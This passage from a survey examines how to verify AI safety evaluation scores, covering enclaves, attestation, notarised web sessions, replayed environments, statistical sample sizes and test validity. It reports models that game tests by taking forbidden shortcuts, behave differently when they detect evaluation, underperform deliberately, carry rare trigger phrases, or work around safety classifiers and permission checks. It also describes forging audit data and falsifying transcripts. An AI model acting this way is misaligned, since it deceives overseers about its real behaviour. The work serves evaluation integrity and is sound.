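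The group tried this on AWS Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 through an outside service. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave, and the paper puts the average at 34%. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave needed more memory. In 210 simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail, the attestation or the answer.

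The proof does not cover the external model and tools. The enclave's code specifies which service it calls, but the user has to trust that service's replies. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and because the code is public, a malicious developer can practise getting past it. Such an attestation would show the customer in the running example that a filter ran, but not how often the model behind it refuses.

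*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that if a developer controls the software that keeps an agent's signed logs, the evidence comes from the party under suspicion. The paper proposes using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of a computer's software. A program hashes the recorded outcome with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM signs this hash along with its stored measurements, which should include a measurement of the model.

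Sokolov tested four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct measurements and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different model measurement | Flagged as a mismatch |
| An old signature with a new nonce | Flagged as expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine signature | Rejected |

This experiment used a software-emulated TPM, a synthetic agent record, and an arbitrary value in place of the model's hash. It therefore shows that the protocol works, but gives no hardware guarantee. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), a follow-up from August, reports a weakness in how an open-source verifier handled the nonce. It also notes that a signed action record doesn't prove the software behaved honestly unless something attests to the software while it runs. Even with real hardware, the method would preserve the false "Access denied" in the example.

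### Signing each result at its source

The service that produces an observation could sign it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service an agent calls writes a receipt containing the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and reply. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner, signs it and posts it to a public log. An evaluator who acted as the owner could hash each observation in the transcript and look for a matching receipt.

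Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took about 0.28. The main obstacle is adoption, because services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption at zero.

The receipts protect against a dishonest host, but not a dishonest service. In the example, the developer runs the practice server, so it would sign the false result. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out.

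The evaluator can reject a run if an observation in its transcript has no receipt. But if the agent did something that doesn't appear in the transcript, such as contacting a service that issues no receipts, the evaluator may never find out. The log's operator could also return some valid receipts and withhold others.

### Proving that data came from a website

Most websites won't sign receipts, and an ordinary encrypted connection doesn't prove to a third party what a site sent. The site and its visitor share the keys that protect their messages, so the visitor could forge a reply from the site.

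TLSNotary prevents this by adding a notary to the visitor's side of the connection, so the site doesn't have to change anything. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the visitor and the notary jointly operate the connection using a cryptographic method that hides the messages from the notary. The notary then signs a commitment to the session. Later, the visitor can reveal some parts of the session and hide others, such as a password.

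Grigor and colleagues measured the delay by sending fixed-size messages to commercial models. They also tried an enclave proxy, which forwards messages to the service and signs a record of them. Times are in seconds per message.

| Model | Direct | Enclave proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
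| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

The proxy is faster, but it reads everything in plain text, so an attacker who breaks the enclave can see passwords and secret prompts. In a trading agent, Grigor and colleagues used the proxy for public market prices and the notary for the model's decisions. They proved that such a combination withstands an attacker only if each of its parts does. An attacker who could corrupt either the notary or the proxy could therefore forge part of the transcript.

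A dishonest notary could help the developer forge a session, but an evaluator can avoid this by acting as the notary itself. The evaluator must still trust the site. For example, a notarised reply from a model service proves which company's server sent it but not which weights produced it. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that their design doesn't stop a host from presenting an old proof as new or showing only the sessions it likes. A timestamp would reveal that a proof is old, but detecting hidden sessions requires a count of runs kept by someone other than the host.

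### Recording and replaying the environment

An evaluator can record a website once and give every agent the same recording. If the evaluator publishes the recording's hash, the recording becomes part of the test data D, and a proof can cover the step that looks up each response.

*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents on recorded websites. The software saves all traffic between a browser and a site, then answers later requests from the saved copy with the network switched off. Requests often contain a timestamp or session number that changes on every visit, so an exact search of the recording would miss them. To match these requests, the software compares two visits and ignores the parts that changed. The group made 15,600 recorded environments this way.

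A recording covers only what somebody did while making it, as *WebAnything* (2026) also points out. If the tested agent clicks a link that the recording agent ignored, there may be no page to show. Kar and colleagues also kept only the sessions in which their agent could finish the task from the recording. In an evaluation, that rule would favour agents that work like the one that made the recordings. Tasks that change something, such as placing an order, are even harder to record, so the group had AI write artificial websites for those tasks.

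Replay can also check the program that runs an agent. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that can rerun this program using saved replies from the model and supported tools. By default, the replay fails if anything differs, such as when the program makes a call with no saved reply or leaves a saved reply unused. A successful replay shows that the program handles the same replies in the same way. It doesn't retest the model, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili doesn't promise exact replay for models on other companies' servers, because those models change without notice.

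The verifier still has to trust whoever made the recording. If the developer recorded the false "Access denied", every replay would reproduce it perfectly.

### Letting the evaluator host the environment

In the five-step example, the simplest solution is for the evaluator to run the practice server. The developer's enclave sends each action to the evaluator, which returns a signed observation with a hash of the transcript so far. The developer can then no longer alter a result or move it to another run. The customer has to trust the evaluator, as it already does when the evaluator's staff grade the answers. The developer's weights stay private, but the evaluator sees everything the agent does.

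Evaluators can host copies of websites too. *WebHarbor* (2026) provides 153 copies with 3,518 tasks, about a third of which require the agent to log in. The copies run offline and reset to the same starting state after each task. AI coding agents wrote them and volunteers checked them, which took 57 people about five months. The checks were needed because, in a pilot of 26 copies, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow features. Scores on these copies are repeatable, but how well they predict behaviour on the real sites depends on how good the copies are.

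### What long runs add

Longer transcripts increase the computation needed to prove each action and slow down notarised messages, as the times for the 32nd message show. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages. The summary then replaces the original observations, so the proof has to cover how the agent produced the summary. Otherwise the developer could leave "Access granted" out of it and get the same effect as falsifying step 3.

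Grigor and colleagues' definition covers only one model that acts in sequence, but some agents divide a task among several copies that work in parallel. KNOX records each copy's work as a branch, and the hash of the branches shows whether one is missing. If the copies share files, the transcript must also record the order of their changes, since the result can depend on which copy edits a file first.

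Retries can affect a score more than most differences between models. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, Kar and colleagues' agent succeeded on 39.2% with one attempt per task and on 68.8% when one success in eight attempts was enough. They report that some earlier evaluations allowed up to five or ten retries when the environment seemed to have caused a failure. A developer that controls the connection could fake such failures, so the registered plan should also state how many attempts are allowed per task and who decides whether the environment failed.

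Time limits are a problem because the proof adds time to the run. With a notary, 32 messages with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds; at the direct speed, they would have taken about 58. An agent with a limit of 100 seconds could therefore finish the task in an ordinary run and fail in the notarised one. An operator can also pause an enclave until time runs out. KNOX records a timeout as an event in the transcript, so a verifier can distinguish a stopped run from an altered one, but cannot tell whether the delay was deliberate. Limiting steps or tokens instead avoids the problem.

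### Why nobody can repeat a live-web result

If a notary certifies every page an agent saw on a live website in March, a verifier can still give the model the recorded history in November and check that it chooses the same actions. But the verifier can't get the March pages from the site again. Once one page differs, the agent has a different history, and all its later actions may change even with the same weights and seed.

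Tests on live websites often break because sites change or block agents. The WebHarbor team found that site changes had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a popular test on 15 live websites, out of date. On Online-Mind2Web, defences against automated visitors blocked about 38% of tasks. *TimeWarp* (2026) expects such defences to become stricter. *WebFovea* (2026) found that in 13 of 100 tasks from another live-web test, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. Sixteen sites were also unreachable from the WebFovea team's network.

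Evaluators respond by dropping or rewriting tasks, which also changes the score. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on the 536 that remained after exclusions. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588 tasks. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult, and another changed a search for a five-star recipe to accept 4.5 stars.

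An evaluation claim for a live-web test should include the dates of the run and a hash of the exact task list. *WebFovea* also recommends storing a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer, so that later readers can check whether the answer was right at the time. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes a low-effort way to find broken tasks: repeat recorded clicks on the live site and check whether they still lead to the same final page. To compare models fairly, *RMSWeb* ran all of them within the same period. A customer who wants to compare the developer's March score with a rival's November score would need new runs of both models.

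## What a verified score leaves unproven about the test

Suppose the developer's proof is valid, its service runs the evaluated weights, and a public log shows only one official run. The customer then knows that the model refused 960 of these 1,000 prompts. But the customer wants to know how the model will treat harmful requests in general, and a proof about a fixed list of prompts can't establish that.

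### Training a model to pass a known test

Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. An auditor wants evidence that the company's model judges claims accurately, but the company sees the audit cases before it commits to a model. It can then forge its training data:

1. It includes every audit case with the correct label.
2. Around each audit case, it adds near-copies that differ slightly in one feature, and labels them all "deny".
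3. It trains a decision tree on this data in the ordinary way until the tree fits every example.

The finished tree approves a claim only if the claim is almost identical to an audit case that deserved approval, so it gets every audit case right and denies nearly everyone else. A proof that the company trained the model correctly doesn't expose the forgery, because the company did train it correctly, but on forged data. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much either, because the company can add more copies of the audit cases until the two sets have nearly the same averages. Two standard statistical tests failed to detect data forged this way.

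The group ran such attacks on six public datasets. It gave the near-copies wrong labels, instead of always "deny", to get accuracy above 99% on the audit and below 30% elsewhere. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair to men and women during the audit, although the model treated them almost completely differently afterwards.

The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On employment data, the networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit cases and 69.8% on other cases. The group didn't test a language model. A language model trained to refuse 1,000 known prompts would probably also learn to refuse similar ones, so the gap might be smaller in the running example.

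Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six, including zkCNN, are vulnerable if the audit data is public, as their designers suggest it could be. In the other three, the model's owner chooses the data used in the check. The proofs in these schemes are correct, but each establishes a fact about only one particular dataset.

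### What fresh prompts can establish

The group's remedy is to have the developer commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases at random from the population it cares about. The developer then proves how the committed model performs on them. zkLLMPoT, the scheme for proving a model's loss, follows the same order.

The test cases are then independent of the model, so the measured score says something about cases outside the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it can be. For n independent prompts,

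P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln(40)/(2δ²)

For a margin of two percentage points (δ = 0.02), n is about 4,600. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts. The last column uses Sable's price for proving 4,096-token answers.

| Margin of error | Prompts needed | Cost of proving every answer |
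|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | $47 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | $295 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | $1,180 |

With 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points, so a score of 96% supports a true refusal rate of at least 91.7%. The margin is wide because the inequality holds for any true rate. An exact calculation for 960 refusals out of 1,000 gives a range of about 94.6% to 97.1%.

Suppose instead that the model had refused all 1,000 prompts. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A perfect score on 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests.

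Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. Google DeepMind's pilot used reserve prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. AILuminate's top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers contain violations, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts with no violations to be 95% confident that a model meets this standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of including at least one case.

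These calculations are also valid only if each prompt adds new information. If the evaluator wrote ten versions of each of 100 requests, and the model responded the same way to all ten, the test would be only as informative as one with 100 prompts, and its margin would be almost 14 points.

Attackers keep trying prompts until one works, rather than choosing them at random. If a model answers 4% of harmful prompts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 different prompts has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

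### Why secret prompts may not be new

Committing to the model's weights before seeing the test doesn't help if the developer already had the prompts, perhaps because the evaluator once sent them to an older model or a contractor posted some online.

A prompt can also be secret without being original. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 42.6% of the benchmarks it reviewed reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included data generated by language models. A lightly reworded public prompt has a different hash from the original but tests almost the same thing. If the evaluator asked a commercial model to write its prompts, a developer could ask the same model for similar ones.

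Each use of a test can make it less secret. Luck and colleagues' attacks worked even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data. They conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data that the developer has largely learned. The auditor can collect new data each time, audit real use continuously, or hide the data with an enclave or with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute on private inputs without sharing them.

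An evaluator can look for leaks by writing half of the prompts after the developer commits to the weights. If the model refuses 98% of 500 old prompts and 92% of 500 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The old prompts may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder, so the same people should write both halves to the same instructions.

### Does the test measure the danger?

Even 4,612 new prompts are useful only if they represent the danger the customer cares about. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". In one of its examples, a person who means no harm asks for the right dose of a drug, and a wrong answer could be dangerous. A thousand requests for help with weapons and break-ins wouldn't test for that danger.

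Researchers call this property construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To see how well benchmarks achieve it, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 conference papers and selected 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed them:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
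| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, and benchmarks for alignment often measured things with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness.

The review covers papers up to 2024 but not developers' private safety tests. Its categories also involve judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that the 16% figure doesn't mean all other reported differences are noise. But the weaknesses are common enough that a customer shouldn't assume a test is valid just because it appeared at a leading conference.

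*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). In the running example, a model that refused every request would score 100%. The evaluator could detect such a model by adding harmless requests that look dangerous, and could compare the refusal score with scores on other tests of harmful requests.

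The format of a test matters too. All the prompts in the running example are single messages, but people can also get a harmful answer through a long conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 both ways, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but in conversations it performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

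In another test, on running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models, and because it used simulated targets instead of people. A valid proof of that score would not have fixed either problem.

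### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

A proof can show that the agreed grader counted 960 refusals, but the grader can be wrong. Suppose it recognises every refusal but only two-thirds of the answers that comply. If it found 38 non-refusals, the actual number would be about 57, and the true score would be 0.94 instead of 0.96. Running 100,000 prompts would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the grader's mistakes. To estimate the grader's error, the evaluator can have people regrade a random sample of answers, including some that the grader counted as refusals.

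Tests of dangerous abilities have a different problem, because a low score is the reassuring result. An agent may fail to break into a practice server because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Verifying the failure proves only that the agent didn't succeed under those conditions, whereas a verified success would prove that it can do the task. Anthropic acknowledges on its alignment blog that different failure rates across models may partly reflect its own failure to find the setup that brings out the behaviour.

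A model's refusals can also hide its abilities, so Anthropic tests some abilities on "helpful-only" versions. A developer that does this then has to explain how the result applies to the model it sells.

A model could also behave well on all ordinary inputs and badly on a rare one, such as a particular phrase. The cause could be deliberate tampering or an accident in training. If the phrase appears in one request in a billion, a random test of 4,612 prompts will almost certainly miss it. Hoeffding's inequality would still hold, because the average failure rate would be tiny, but anyone who knew the phrase could cause a failure every time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

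### When a model recognises a test

A model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. The proof would still be valid, since the committed weights did produce those answers, but the answers might not represent the model's behaviour in normal use.

Some evidence supports the common expectation that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an artificial task that tempted models to take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took only a couple of days.

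Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test but sometimes misbehaved because of it. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that this tends to happen when Gemini treats the situation as a puzzle that calls for unconventional solutions, or as a simulation without consequences.

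Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety evaluations of agents with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. A customer therefore can't correct for a model recognizing the test by subtracting a few points from the 960, because the true figure could be higher or lower.

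Developers' safety reports now discuss whether models recognize tests and deliberately underperform on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on the reliability of its own alignment assessment, including an analysis of the model's internal states. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance. But the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

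For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic measured how often recognising a test seemed to affect the model's choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The criticism is fair because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell how to adjust the other results.

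An evaluator normally needs the weights to examine a model's internal states, but an attested program in an enclave could do the analysis and release only the agreed figures. An enclave could also run the model on real users' requests that must stay private, so that the evaluator could compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

### Can a proof make a weak test look strong?

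Luck and colleagues warn that guarantees tied to one audit can create "a false sense of security". A customer who reads that a safety score is cryptographically verified may assume that the cryptography proves the model is safe. A developer has a commercial reason to encourage this assumption, because "verified safe" sells better than "refused 960 of 1,000 prompts, according to this grader".

Verification could also push developers towards worse tests. Exact-match scoring takes little computation to prove, but a week of attacks by skilled people can't be proven in the same way. If customers demand verified scores, developers may spend their money on tests whose results they can prove, even where human testers would have found more problems.

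An unverified score has the same weaknesses as a verified one, and it may also be invented. Verification removes that doubt, so critics can concentrate on the test. It also makes criticism harder to dodge. If a critic shows that the prompts were too easy, the developer can't answer that it used a harder set or a different version of the model, because the verified claim identifies both.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading AI evaluations like any other scientific experiment, by asking what was measured and which claims that supports. Proofs and attestations help answer the first question but not the second. On balance, the reply is stronger, as long as the published claim stays narrow and people can examine the test. MLCommons sets a good example by stating that a good result on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses.

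### Criticising a test that outsiders can't read

The reply is much weaker when the test is secret. Bean and colleagues could criticise hundreds of benchmarks because researchers had published descriptions of them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard. The comparison was possible only because the developers had disclosed some of their methods. A customer who has only a Merkle root can't tell whether 200 of the 1,000 prompts are duplicates or half are harmless.

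Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. An evaluator with a secret test could similarly let independent experts read the prompts and sign a critique that includes the test's Merkle root. Customers would have to trust the experts, but could choose ones with no stake in the developer or the evaluator.

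Much of a test doesn't need to be secret. The evaluator can publish its definition of a harmful request, how it chose the prompts, how many prompts cover each topic, and the grader's error rate. It can usually also publish the grader's instructions, which the example claim shows only as a hash.

The evaluator can also open a random sample of the prompts after the run. If 10% of the 1,000 prompts are defective, a sample of 50 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one defective prompt. The evaluator has to replace the prompts it opens, and should show any containing dangerous information only to qualified reviewers.

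If the evaluator plans to use each test only once, it can publish all the harmless prompts afterwards with their salts, and anyone can confirm that they belong to the original Merkle tree. The evaluator loses little by doing this after a zero-knowledge proof, because it needs new prompts for the next model anyway.
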